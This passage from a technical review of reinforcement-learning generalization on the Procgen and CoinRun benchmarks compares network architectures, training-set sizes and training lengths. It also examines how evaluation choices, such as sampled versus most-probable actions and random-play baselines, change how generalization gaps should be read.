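| 500 | 70.54 | 80.25 | 9.71 | 1.31 | 8.40 |
| 1,000 | 72.51 | 84.84 | 12.33 | 2.01 | 10.32 |
| 2,000 | 75.60 | 90.92 | 15.32 | 5.17 | 10.15 |
| 4,000 | 78.35 | 95.87 | 17.52 | 7.52 | 10.00 |
| 8,000 | 84.02 | 97.29 | 13.27 | 9.19 | 4.08 |
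| 12,000 | 86.41 | 97.51 | 11.10 | 9.03 | 2.07 |
| 16,000 | 87.58 | 97.77 | 10.19 | 8.80 | 1.39 |
| Unlimited | 90.04 | 98.29 | 8.25 | 7.24 | 1.01 |

With 500 or 1,000 training levels, both networks solve nearly all the levels they train on, but IMPALA-CNN does better on new levels because it overfits less. With 8,000 or more, neither network overfits much, but Nature-CNN solves only about 89 percent of its training levels. IMPALA-CNN's lead on new levels is largest at 4,000 training levels, where Nature-CNN both overfits and fails to solve some of the levels it trains on.

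Switching from Nature-CNN to IMPALA-CNN can improve generalization as much as adding many more training levels. IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 500 levels beat Nature-CNN agents trained on 4,000, and those trained on 1,000 beat Nature-CNN agents trained on 8,000. With 2,000 levels, IMPALA-CNN agents did about as well as Nature-CNN agents with an unlimited supply.

With 100 levels, changing the network would bring no measurable gain. Scores varied by 1 to 2 points between runs, so a small advantage could have gone unnoticed, but a 10-point advantage would have shown. Both networks can probably memorize 100 levels so easily that they learn little that generalizes. The Sonic results fit this explanation, since the same two networks did about equally badly on held-out levels after training on 47 levels. Comparing networks on very few levels can therefore miss a difference that is large on a few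 thousand.

### Deeper and wider networks

Cobbe and colleagues also built IMPALA-Large, which has five stages instead of three and twice as many channels in each layer. A channel is the output of one filter, so more channels let a layer detect more patterns. They trained IMPALA-Large on 500 CoinRun levels and on unlimited levels, and it did better than IMPALA-CNN in both cases. Even larger networks brought diminishing returns and could take much longer to train.

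They warn against judging a network only by how fast it learns with unlimited levels. Well-chosen training settings can speed up this learning without improving generalization from a fixed set of levels. They consider training on a fixed set the more useful test.

In Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues changed only the width of IMPALA-CNN, multiplying the number of channels in every layer by 1, 2 or 4. Each layer's weights connect its input channels to its output channels, so multiplying both by $k$ multiplies the number of parameters by about $k^2$, and the widest IMPALA-CNN has about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. They also included Nature-CNN for comparison.

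They also had to adjust the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Their method of initializing the network makes the starting weights smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ when the layers are $k$ times as wide. They reduced the learning rate by the same factor to keep updates in proportion:

$$\text{learning rate} = \frac{5 \times 10^{-4}}{\sqrt{k}}$$

This gives about $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ at double width and $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ at four times the width. They tried other batch sizes and numbers of passes over the data but found no other obvious gains.

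Wider networks did better on new levels after training on 500 levels, and they learned faster when training levels were unlimited. The gains were larger in some games than in others. Nature-CNN hardly learned at all, so training it on more levels cannot help much.

Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, tested the same three widths on 500 levels of six Procgen games. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that trains on blends of images from different levels. Blending improved test scores at all three widths, so a wider network was not a substitute for this regularization. They varied the number of levels in a separate experiment, but not together with width.

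### Average pooling and sharper images

A network's parameter count can be a poor guide to how well it generalizes. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) reports better test scores from a network with fewer parameters. The idea came from a programming mistake that removed most of the weights from one layer of IMPALA-CNN, yet left the agent still playing well.

In a double-width IMPALA-CNN, the last convolutional stage outputs 64 grids of 8 by 8 numbers, and each grid shows where in the image a certain feature appears. IMPALA-CNN feeds all 4,096 numbers into a layer with 256 outputs, which requires more than a million weights. Trumpp and colleagues' Impoola-CNN first averages each grid into a single number, so the same layer has only 64 inputs. This reduces the whole network from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488.

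After PPO training on 200 easy-mode levels of each of the sixteen Procgen games, the widest Impoola-CNN scored 17 percent higher on new levels than the widest IMPALA-CNN tested, with 35 percent fewer parameters. At double width, the two networks' training scores were fairly close, so most of Impoola-CNN's advantage on new levels came from a smaller gap between training and test scores.

Averaging discards most of the information about where things are in the image, so the policy is less sensitive to absolute position. In BigFish, shifting all the fish together changed the IMPALA-CNN agent's choices substantially but affected the Impoola-CNN agent's much less. Position matters more in games where the camera follows the player, because an object's place in the image then shows where it is relative to the player. IMPALA-CNN did better than Impoola-CNN in two of these games, CoinRun and Ninja,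 especially early in training.

*Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* extends the comparison to image resolutions between 48 by 48 and 112 by 112 pixels. Higher resolutions show the agent the same part of the level in more detail. IMPALA-CNN's best average normalized test score was 0.527, at 80 by 80 pixels. Impoola-CNN's best was 0.674, 28 percent higher, at 112 by 112 pixels. Both results came from networks four times the standard width.

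Agents scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels in most configurations, so most of the improvement had to come from a smaller gap between scores on training levels and new ones. For the widest Impoola-CNN, the gap fell from about 0.3 at the lowest resolution to 0.23 at the highest. Reducing the outputs of IMPALA-CNN's large layer from 256 to 50, which limits how much information reaches the policy, lowered its score on training levels but raised it on new ones.

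Higher image resolution can also improve scores on both training and new levels. In hard-mode StarPilot, where agents have to track small projectiles, both scores rose as the resolution increased from 64 by 64 to 224 by 224 pixels, and the gap between them stayed small. Training takes about 2.7 times as long at 112 by 112 pixels as at 64 by 64.

Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, used VSOP, an algorithm that explores by randomly switching off parts of the policy network. They gave the agent the last 16 images instead of one, used convolutions that span time as well as space, and doubled the network's width. With 200 training levels, the average shortfall from a perfect normalized score on new levels fell from 0.58 to 0.36.

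The middle half of their agents' scores averaged 0.70, slightly above the best Impoola-CNN result of 0.674 two years later. The improvement cannot be credited to size alone, because the largest version also used a different learning rate and batch size, and trained on each batch of recorded play once instead of three times.

Adding eight images and the new convolutions to PPO did not help and lowered test scores in some games. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO keeps collecting similar data, which larger networks memorize more easily. If they are right, the larger network should become more useful to PPO as the number of levels grows. They trained only on 200 levels, so their results cannot test this prediction.

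### Experiments that vary both the network and the level count

Only the CoinRun comparison of Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN covers enough level counts to plot a curve for each network. The table lists the level counts in each comparison.

| Source | Change to the network or its input | Level counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | Nature-CNN or IMPALA-CNN | Nine, from 100 to unlimited |
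| Cobbe and colleagues, CoinRun | IMPALA-Large | 500 and unlimited |
| Cobbe and colleagues, Procgen | Three widths, and Nature-CNN | 500 and unlimited |
| Trumpp and colleagues | Average pooling | 200 and unlimited in easy mode; 1,000 and unlimited in hard mode |
| *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* | Average pooling and resolution | 200 and unlimited; a finite set in hard mode |
| Wang and colleagues | Three widths | 500 |
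| Jesson and Jiang | More images, new convolutions, greater width | 200 |

Results from easy and hard mode cannot be treated as points on a single curve over the number of levels, because difficulty and training time also change. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* also gives the size of its hard-mode training set as 500 levels in its description of the experiment and 1,000 in its results.

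Comparing a finite set with unlimited levels is more informative when the difficulty stays the same. Higher resolution helped less with unlimited levels than with 200, so part of its benefit may come from reducing overfitting. Impoola-CNN still beat IMPALA-CNN with unlimited levels, so average pooling also helps when there is no fixed set of levels to overfit.

Results at only two level counts cannot show where a network's advantage is largest. In CoinRun, IMPALA-CNN's lead was 9.7 points with 500 levels, 17.5 with 4,000, and 8.3 with unlimited levels. The first and last results alone would suggest that the number of levels hardly matters. The advantage of wider networks in Procgen could have a similar peak, but finding it would require training each width on several thousand levels as well.

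Differences in learning rate also make it hard to combine results from different studies, because two networks with the same name and width may have trained quite differently. At double width, Trumpp and colleagues use the same rate as Cobbe and colleagues, $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$. But the formula in Trumpp and colleagues' paper raises the rate in proportion to width. At four times the standard width it gives $7 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly three times the rate that Cobbe and colleagues used at that width.

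### What changes when the training budget is fixed

When total training time is fixed, the agent spends less time on each CoinRun level as the training set grows, from 2.56 million timesteps per level with 100 levels to 16,000 with 16,000 levels. The number of updates stays the same, at about 94,000, because each agent goes through about 3,900 rounds of play and PPO makes three passes over the data from each round, with eight batches per pass. But the agent returns to each level less often. If an episode lasts 200 timesteps on average, a round contains about 330 episodes. Each level then comes up about three times per round with 100 levels, but only about once in 49 rounds with 16,000. Over 49 rounds, the agent goes through more than a thousand updates, based mostly on other levels.

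Better test scores on the usual curve could therefore come from more variety or from less repetition. Training scores are also ambiguous, because agents trained on more levels may score lower only because they have practiced each one less.

The experiment by Mandi and colleagues suggests that training score depends on more than the amount of practice per level. Ordinary PPO's training score fell as the number of levels grew from 100 to 10,000, which cut practice from 1 million timesteps per level to 10,000. But for RL², a method whose agents carry memory from one attempt at a level to the next, the training score rose from 4.7 to 7.8 despite the same cut. Each score comes from only one agent, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

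To separate the effects of variety and repetition, a researcher could train agents on several level counts and test them at several points during training. The table shows the average timesteps per level in such an experiment.

| Level count | After 25.6 million timesteps | After 256 million | After 2.56 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 256,000 | 2.56 million | 25.6 million |
| 1,000 | 25,600 | 256,000 | 2.56 million |
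| 10,000 | 2,560 | 25,600 | 256,000 |
| Unlimited | One attempt | One attempt | One attempt |

Each column would show how test scores change with the number of levels at a fixed training budget. Each row would show how longer training affects agents with the same levels. The unlimited row is the control, because those agents train for longer without repeating levels. If their test scores kept rising while the scores of agents with 1,000 levels stopped rising or fell, repetition would be the likely reason. The researcher could also compare agents that had 256,000 timesteps per level on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels, to see whether more levels help when practice per level stays the same.

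No design can change the number of levels while holding both total timesteps and timesteps per level fixed, but the control shows how much the longer training contributes alone. One long run per row would be enough, because the researcher could test the agent along the way. At the Procgen paper's rate of about 24 GPU-hours per 200 million timesteps, four runs of each row would take about 4,900 GPU-hours for one game, less than half the GPU time used for the original curves for all sixteen games.

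### Longer training on the same levels

Existing evidence suggests that long training on a small set of levels eventually stops helping agents on new ones. In Heist, it raised only the training score. In Maze with 50 levels, it pushed PPO's test score below that of random play. In Sonic, it eventually stopped making agents a better starting point for new levels.

The gap between training and test scores can widen because the training score rises or because the test score falls. In *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, agents had average training scores of about 0.9 after 25 million timesteps on 200 Procgen levels. If the maximum is close to 1.0, longer training could raise those scores by only about 0.1, so the average gap could widen by more than that only if agents got worse on new levels.

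The two CoinRun experiments can be compared over a wider range of level counts, but only roughly, because the one with the five-layer network probably trained its agents about eight times as long. The table shows the percentage of new levels that agents solved. In the last row, the first two columns give the scores at 8,000 and 12,000 levels because Cobbe and colleagues did not test 10,000.

| Level count | Nature-CNN, 256 million timesteps | IMPALA-CNN, 256 million | Five-layer network, about 2 billion |
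|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 63.0 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| 10,000 | 84.0–86.4 | 97.3–97.5 | 97.5 |

With 1,000 levels, the five-layer network solved 99.7 percent of its training levels but did only slightly better than Nature-CNN on new ones. With 10,000 levels, it matched IMPALA-CNN, which has three times as many convolutional layers. Long training may have made up for a shallower network only when there were enough levels to learn from. The networks and training settings also differed, so this is only a possible explanation.

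Comparing five-layer agents trained on 10,000 levels with IMPALA-CNN agents trained on 1,000 gives better evidence that variety matters. Both had similar practice on each level, about 200,000 timesteps for the five-layer agents and 256,000 for the IMPALA-CNN agents. The five-layer agents solved 97.5 percent of new levels, with a generalization gap of 1.9 points, while the IMPALA-CNN agents solved 84.8 percent, with a gap of 12.9 points. Longer training alone cannot explain the difference, because five-layer agents that trained just as long on 1,000 levels solved only 74 percent of new ones. A deeper network cannot explain it either, because IMPALA-CNN is the deeper of the two.

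More training can help for much longer when there is no fixed set of levels to memorize. CoinRun-Platforms agents with unlimited levels kept improving for about 6 billion timesteps. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 8 billion timesteps, 40 times Procgen's usual length, to estimate the highest practical scores in StarPilot and FruitBot, and judged the results very close to optimal.

The length of training can also change which network looks better. Trumpp and colleagues found that IMPALA-CNN's early lead in games with a player-centred view disappeared in hard mode, where agents trained on 1,000 levels for 100 million timesteps. IMPALA-CNN's test scores levelled off early, and Impoola-CNN finished ahead. They suggest that information about position helps early in training but later makes overfitting easier.

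### When PPO stops improving

A test score can level off or fall for reasons other than overfitting. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, found that PPO can also stop improving because it changes the policy too much after each round of play. Each round gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would help. If PPO moves the policy further than that estimate justifies, the policy keeps changing without getting better.

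They demonstrated this with simulated robots that had 512 different generated bodies. Some agents' scores plateaued even though their policies were still changing a lot. When the researchers limited these changes more strictly and resumed training, the agents improved again and reached the same final score as agents trained with the stricter limit. Loosening the limit made good agents fall to the lower plateau. The agents were trained and scored on the same 512 bodies, so a failure to generalize to new ones could not explain the plateau.

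Making more passes over each batch of play can also cause an early plateau, particularly when the limit on policy changes is loose. Collecting more play before each update helps because it makes the estimate less noisy and makes PPO change the policy less for a given amount of play. Beukman and colleagues therefore recommend running more copies of the game in parallel while keeping the learning rate and the size of each small batch the same.

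Their largest experiment used Kinetix, which generates 2D physics puzzles and control tasks. With the usual 2,048 copies of the environment, scores levelled off before 10 billion timesteps and then started to fall, but agents trained with 1,048,576 copies kept improving up to a trillion timesteps. Each copy ran for 256 timesteps per round, so one round contained about 268 million timesteps, more than Cobbe and colleagues used for an entire training run on CoinRun. The experiment needed 128 GPUs.

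Kinetix agents train on a changing selection from an effectively unlimited supply of tasks, and Beukman and colleagues scored them on a random sample from the same distribution, so the falling scores cannot come from memorizing a small fixed training set. In an experiment with a fixed set of levels, the agent is overfitting if its training score keeps rising while its test score falls. If both scores stop rising well below the maximum, PPO may be changing the policy too much, although the network could also be too small or the agent might not be exploring enough.

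Stagnation could also affect the shape of the usual curve. Procgen's hard-mode agents play 256 copies of the game at a time, however many levels are in the training set. With 100 levels, a round can include most of them several times, but with 100,000 it includes only a tiny fraction. If levels differ in what they require, each update with the larger set depends more on which levels happened to come up. Cobbe and colleagues suspected a similar problem with the Rainbow algorithm, which learned Procgen games poorly until they averaged its updates over eight parallel workers. If PPO has the same problem, more parallel copies might raise its scores with very large training sets.

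Beukman and colleagues found that the best limit on PPO's policy changes becomes stricter as the training budget grows. This has not been shown for Procgen. They studied tasks with frequent rewards, while CoinRun and Maze give a single reward at the end. If it does apply, a researcher who extended a CoinRun run from 256 million to 2.56 billion timesteps without adjusting PPO could wrongly attribute stagnation to repeating the same levels.

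## The 200-level protocol and how to read its gap

Training agents on many different numbers of levels costs too much for most researchers, so they usually follow the protocol from the Procgen paper. They train on a single set of 200 or 500 levels and report how well the agents play new ones. This measures generalization for only one number of training levels, and the gap between training and test scores is easy to misread. In one experiment with 200 levels of Heist, the gap was almost 4 points, but the agents' scores on new levels were indistinguishable from random play.

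### The two versions of the protocol

Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million timesteps in hard mode, or on 200 levels for 25 million timesteps in easy mode. They test agents zero-shot on the full distribution of levels in the same mode. Levels vary widely in difficulty within each mode, and the mode changes the overall mix of difficulties.

An easy-mode PPO run takes about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 24 in hard mode. Three runs of each of the sixteen games therefore take 144 GPU-hours instead of about 1,150, which probably explains why so many later studies use easy mode.

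Cobbe and colleagues chose a single set of 500 levels partly to save computation and partly because agents are just beginning to generalize at about that number, which leaves a better method plenty of room to raise test scores. They had also used 500 levels in CoinRun. They do not explain why they chose 200 levels for easy mode. Their curves cover only hard mode, so we cannot tell from them whether agents trained on 200 easy levels are also just beginning to generalize.

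Cobbe and colleagues call the training length of 200 million timesteps an arbitrary choice that follows common practice on Atari. They set no formal limit on training time for tests of generalization.

### Normalized return

Scores in different games are on different scales, so Cobbe and colleagues convert each game's average score $R$ to a normalized return before averaging across games:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

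$R_{\min}$ is the score of a policy trained without seeing the screen. $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, or an estimate of it in games where the limit is hard to calculate. In easy-mode Heist, $R_{\min}$ is 3.5 and $R_{\max}$ is 10, so a score of 6.75 normalizes to 0.5.

A normalized return of 0 is the score of an agent that cannot see the screen but can still learn which buttons tend to work. Trumpp and colleagues describe 0 as random play, but random play can score lower. In CoinRun, the agent that cannot see the screen scores 5, while Keshari measured 3.28 for random play on new levels, a normalized return of −0.34.

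Normalization also does not show where a gap lies in relation to random play, because $R_{\min}$ cancels out of the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_{\text{train}} - R_{\text{test}}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

In Heist, an agent whose score drops from 10 on training levels to 6 on new levels has the same normalized gap, 0.62, as an agent whose score drops from 7 to 3. The first agent still solves most new levels, while the second does about as well as random play.

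The choice of average can matter as much as the choice of scale. Cobbe and colleagues use the mean across games, but many later papers use the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports three averages of the same test results. The paper's own algorithm scored 0.07 higher than PPO by the mean (0.40 against 0.33), 0.02 higher by the median (0.40 against 0.38) and 0.12 higher by the interquartile mean (0.39 against 0.27).

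### What a single training set hides

A test score for one training-set size does not show how much an agent would gain from training on more levels. For example, the 500-level results alone would not show that larger training sets roughly double scores in CaveFlyer but hardly change them in BossFight.

Repeated runs also do not show how much the result depends on the particular training levels. Many studies use the same ones. For example, Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) trained on seeds 0 to 199 in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Sharing a training set makes methods easier to compare, but the variation between runs then reflects only chance in training and testing. The CoinRun experiments drew new levels for each run, so their variation also reflects the choice of levels.

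### The NeurIPS 2020 competition

A public competition at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, tested agents both with and without a limit on training levels. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes its rules and results. Teams submitted their training code, and the organizers ran it. Every agent trained for at most 8 million timesteps, about a third of the usual easy-mode length, and had two hours on one GPU.

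The warm-up and first round had no level limit. In the second round, agents could train on only 200 levels of each game, and the organizers tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen levels. Four of the ten games in that round were new games the teams never saw, so nobody could tune an agent to them by hand.

The ten best teams went on to a final with all sixteen Procgen games and the four hidden ones. The final had one track with 200 training levels and another with unlimited levels. The table shows the mean normalized test return for some entries.

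| Entry | 200 levels | Unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 | 0.768 | 0.160 |
| MSRL | 0.529 | 0.670 | 0.141 |
| Gamma | 0.490 | 0.723 | 0.233 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 | 0.734 | 0.290 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 | 0.692 | 0.322 |
| Organizers' PPO baseline | 0.200 | 0.370 | 0.169 |

The last column shows how much worse an entry did when it had only 200 levels to train on, with the same number of timesteps. It is not a generalization gap, because both scores come from randomly chosen test levels.

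TRI won both tracks, but the other rankings differed a lot between them. Joao Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL came seventh with unlimited levels and second with 200. Across the ten finalists, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.30, where 1 would mean identical order. An agent that learns quickly from unlimited levels may therefore not be the best choice when levels are limited.

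The differences do not come entirely from the level limit. Teams could enter a different agent in each track, and the organizers counted only the best of three trials, which favours entries whose results vary a lot.

### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

The 200-level training set is still standard. Garcin and colleagues used it with 25 million timesteps in 2025, as did *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* in 2026. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses the same split, but first trains a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to each action, on a million recorded timesteps per game from the 200 levels. Agents then train inside that model and are tested on levels 201 onwards.

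Researchers vary the hard-mode settings more. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the 500 levels but covers only eight games and cuts training to 50 million timesteps to save time. The table shows how much practice agents get on each level under these settings.

| Setting | Level count | Total timesteps | Timesteps per level |
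|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended hard mode | 500 | 200 million | 400,000 |
| Recommended easy mode | 200 | 25 million | 125,000 |
| Competition, limited track | 200 | 8 million | 40,000 |
| Trumpp and colleagues, hard mode | 1,000 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 500 | 50 million | 100,000 |

Two papers with the same level count and training length may still report different things. Garcin and colleagues divide each game's score by PPO's, so a normalized score of 1 means the agent matched PPO, not that it played almost perfectly. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also uses 200 levels and 25 million timesteps, but half the levels are easy and half are hard. Its main results are scores on those training levels, so they measure how well agents learn a fixed set of levels rather than how well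 the agents generalize.

### Comparing agents with random play

Keshari proposed comparing both scores with a random floor, the score of an agent that picks each of the 15 actions with equal probability. The random agent plays the same levels as the trained agents, with the same evaluation code. Measuring the floor takes minutes because it requires no training.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy-mode levels of eight games for 8 million timesteps. Each game had six runs, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines features from all three stages of the network. Each agent then played 384 test episodes on 100 new levels.

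An agent commonly uses its policy's action probabilities in one of two ways. It can sample, drawing each action at random according to its probability, as it does during training, or it can always take the most probable action, which researchers call greedy or argmax play. The table gives the average score on new levels for the same trained agents under both rules.

| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
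|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

With sampled actions, the agents scored clearly above the floor in StarPilot, FruitBot, Miner, CoinRun and Dodgeball. In BigFish and BossFight, all six agents beat the floor, but their scores varied too much for the average to pass Keshari's statistical test. Much of that variation came from differences between the networks. In BigFish, the IMPALA-CNN agents averaged 1.22, while the other agents averaged 4.42.

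In Heist, the trained agents' scores were not clearly different from a random agent's. An agent gets 10 points for stealing the gem and nothing otherwise, so its average score gives the share of levels it solved. The trained agents solved about 29 percent of new levels and the random agent about 32 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the trained agents' average score minus the random agent's runs from −0.86 to 0.31 points. The trained agents could be slightly better or worse than random play, but a large advantage is unlikely.

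This floor changes the meaning of some earlier comparisons. On 200 Heist levels, IDAAC raised the test score from PPO's 2.4 to 3.5, which may be only about as good as random play. ExpGen's 7.4 is far above the floor. Those experiments used other test levels, so their exact floor could differ from 3.15.

### Why the most probable action can be a bad choice

In Miner, the same agents scored five times the random floor when they sampled their actions and half the floor when they always took the most probable one. This happened in all six runs. Someone who tested them only on their most probable actions would conclude they had learned nothing useful for new levels.

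Changing the rule does not always shift scores in the same direction, so no fixed correction can convert a score under one rule into a score under the other. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action raised the test score by almost 3 points, while in StarPilot the two rules gave similar results.

Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action hurts agents when they are unsure what to do, because they can keep repeating the same failed move, as in the three-door example. Mohanty and colleagues report that the competition's Gamma team had the same problem. Its agent got stuck when it took the most probable action, but died too early on new levels when it sampled its actions. The team chose to sample from probabilities shifted towards the most likely actions, which improved scores in every game.

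Another possible explanation is that many of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing in a given game. Miner, for example, has three actions that all move left. If an agent gives each of them a probability of 0.2 and gives "down" 0.3, it will move left 60 percent of the time when it samples, but always go down when it takes the most probable action. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest total. Scores in Miner and Heist did not rise, so duplicate actions are probably not the main cause. The test is imperfect because some actions are equivalent only in certain situations.

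Duplicate actions also make it harder to judge whether an agent has finished learning. A possible check is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With 15 actions, the maximum entropy is $\ln 15$, or about 2.71. The Miner agents played far better than chance even though their entropy averaged 2.09, or 77 percent of the maximum. Two-thirds of that entropy came from spreading probability across actions with identical effects. High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned little, but it is a reason to compare the agent with the random floor.

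The action rule also changes the generalization gap. In Heist, the gap was 1.54 with sampled actions and 0.71 with the most probable action. But agents that took the most probable action scored 1.16 on training levels and 0.45 on new ones, both well below random play, so the smaller gap does not mean they generalized better.

### Results after 25 million timesteps

Keshari also trained agents on three of the games for 25 million timesteps. The table compares these runs with the shorter ones, and all results use sampled actions.

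| Game | Timesteps | Training | Held-out | Gap | Floor on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 8 million | 18.12 | 18.35 | −0.23 | 1.67 |
| StarPilot | 25 million | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 | 1.67 |
| FruitBot | 8 million | 24.10 | 22.89 | 1.22 | −2.66 |
| FruitBot | 25 million | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 | −2.66 |
| Heist | 8 million | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 | 3.15 |
| Heist | 25 million | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 | 3.15 |

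The gap widened in all three games, but for different reasons. StarPilot agents improved on both training and new levels, but more on the training levels. FruitBot agents improved on the training levels and got slightly worse on new ones. In Heist, only the training score rose, to well above random play's score of 3.54.

These results don't isolate the effect of training time, because the shorter runs used 16 parallel copies of the game and the longer ones used 256. Each round of play in the longer runs therefore supplied 16 times as much data, but there were only about 381 rounds, compared with 1,953 in the shorter runs. Beukman and colleagues found that more parallel copies can help PPO keep improving, so the larger batches could explain some or all of the higher training scores in Heist. Testing the 256-copy agents after 8 million timesteps would show how much of the change came from longer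 training.

### Evaluation code and the choice of test levels

The action rule matters most when papers do not mention it. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark and Impoola-CNN. Eleven of the projects test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample the actions of agents trained with PPO and similar methods. Nine of them sample by default, without explicitly choosing a rule in their evaluation code.

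Sampling actions on both training and held-out levels makes the comparison between them fair, and Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong. The problem is with comparing results across papers. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, for instance, evaluates its agent using the most probable action, so its scores could differ from those of an identical agent whose actions were sampled.

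Six of the eleven projects also report a running average of scores from test episodes played during training. The agent keeps changing while these episodes accumulate, so the average covers several versions of the policy and doesn't exactly measure any one of them. The training score is the same kind of average, so the two are at least comparable. Keshari did not measure how far such averages are from the final agent's score.

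The choice of test levels also affects the results. Unless a researcher fixes the random seed that selects them, Procgen picks different levels each time, even for the same trained agent. Keshari compared the test scores of the two networks in Heist on three selections of levels. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the networks were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. Whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 therefore depended on the selection.

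Missing seeds also make published results hard to check. Klein and colleagues struggled to reproduce an earlier Procgen study and gave three likely reasons: its unseeded code, differences in software versions, and differences in how the method was implemented.

More test episodes would reduce the noise. In a game like Heist, where an agent scores either 0 or 10, chance in the outcomes of $n$ independent episodes gives the average score a standard error of

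$$10\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of levels the agent solves. For an agent that solves 30 percent, this is 0.46 points with 100 episodes, 0.23 with 384 and 0.09 with 2,500. Klein and colleagues used 100 parallel copies of the game for their final test, Keshari used 384 episodes per agent, and Trumpp and colleagues used 2,500. Averaging several training runs reduces the error further. Replaying the same 100 levels does not remove the uncertainty about whether those levels are typical, though comparing the agent with random play on the same levels helps.

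### Limits of the random-floor study

Keshari, an independent researcher working alone, tested only one algorithm on half of the Procgen games, with six runs per game for most comparisons. Keshari wrote the statistical analysis plan after seeing initial results, then repeated the tests with additional sets of levels.

The agents were also weak. Their mean normalized test return was 0.19 after 8 million timesteps, compared with the 0.33 reported for PPO after the standard 25 million. Keshari left out the usual rescaling of rewards and used few parallel copies, and both choices probably contributed to the low score. The competition's PPO baseline scored 0.20 after the same number of timesteps, although on a different set of games, so these agents may be typical of short runs. Better-trained agents might put more probability on a single action, in which case it would matter less whether they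 sampled an action or took the most probable one.

Weak training is a less convincing explanation for the Heist result. Klein and colleagues' ordinary PPO agents scored 6.78 on 200 training levels of Heist and only 3.68 on new ones, much like Keshari's longer runs. Their test score is about half a point above Keshari's floor, but they tested on different levels and did not measure their own floor, so it is unclear whether their agents beat random play.

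Beating random play is a low standard. Keshari's Dodgeball agents scored 1.09, clearly above the 0.47 from random play but below the 1.5 that an agent can get without seeing the screen. A useful comparison would include both baselines.

### Reading one gap

A paper has to report both training and test scores, because the same generalization gap can come from very different results. Keshari's PPO agents, trained on 200 Heist levels, solved 69 percent of training levels and 30 percent of new ones, a gap of 3.94 points. Agents that solved every training level and 61 percent of new ones would have the same gap, but theirs would be a strong result.

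It also has to give the random floor on both sets of levels, because one set may be easier than the other. Subtracting the floor from each score shows how much of the agents' advantage over random play carried over to new levels:

$$\text{share carried over} = \frac{R_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{test}}}{R_{\text{train}} - F_{\text{train}}}$$

Here $F$, the floor, is the score of random play. In Heist, the agents scored 3.40 points above the floor on training levels and 0.15 below it on new ones, so the share is −4 percent, or effectively zero. In FruitBot, the gap was larger, at 5.92 points, but 81 percent of the advantage over the floor carried over to new levels. Ranking the two games by raw gap would therefore wrongly show better generalization in Heist. The share is meaningful only when the training score is clearly above the floor, which was not the case in Heist after 8 million timesteps.

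The gap also depends on how agents choose actions. If the same Heist agents always take the most probable action, the gap shrinks to 2.62, but their training score falls to 3.55, the same as random play. A reader who doesn't know the action rule could mistake the smaller gap for better generalization. The paper should also report whether the scores come from the final agent, how many runs and test episodes they cover, and whether every agent faced the same test levels. Without these details, a reader may not be able to tell whether a difference between two methods comes from how the researchers tested them.

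In Heist, these agents learned to play their 200 training levels much better than chance, but none of that advantage measurably carried over to new levels. ExpGen did far better on new levels with a training set of the same size, so the gap does not show that 200 levels are too few for Heist. It also does not show how many levels PPO would need. Measuring that would require training PPO on larger sets with the same settings to see where its test score rises above the floor.

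## Getting better test scores from a fixed set of levels

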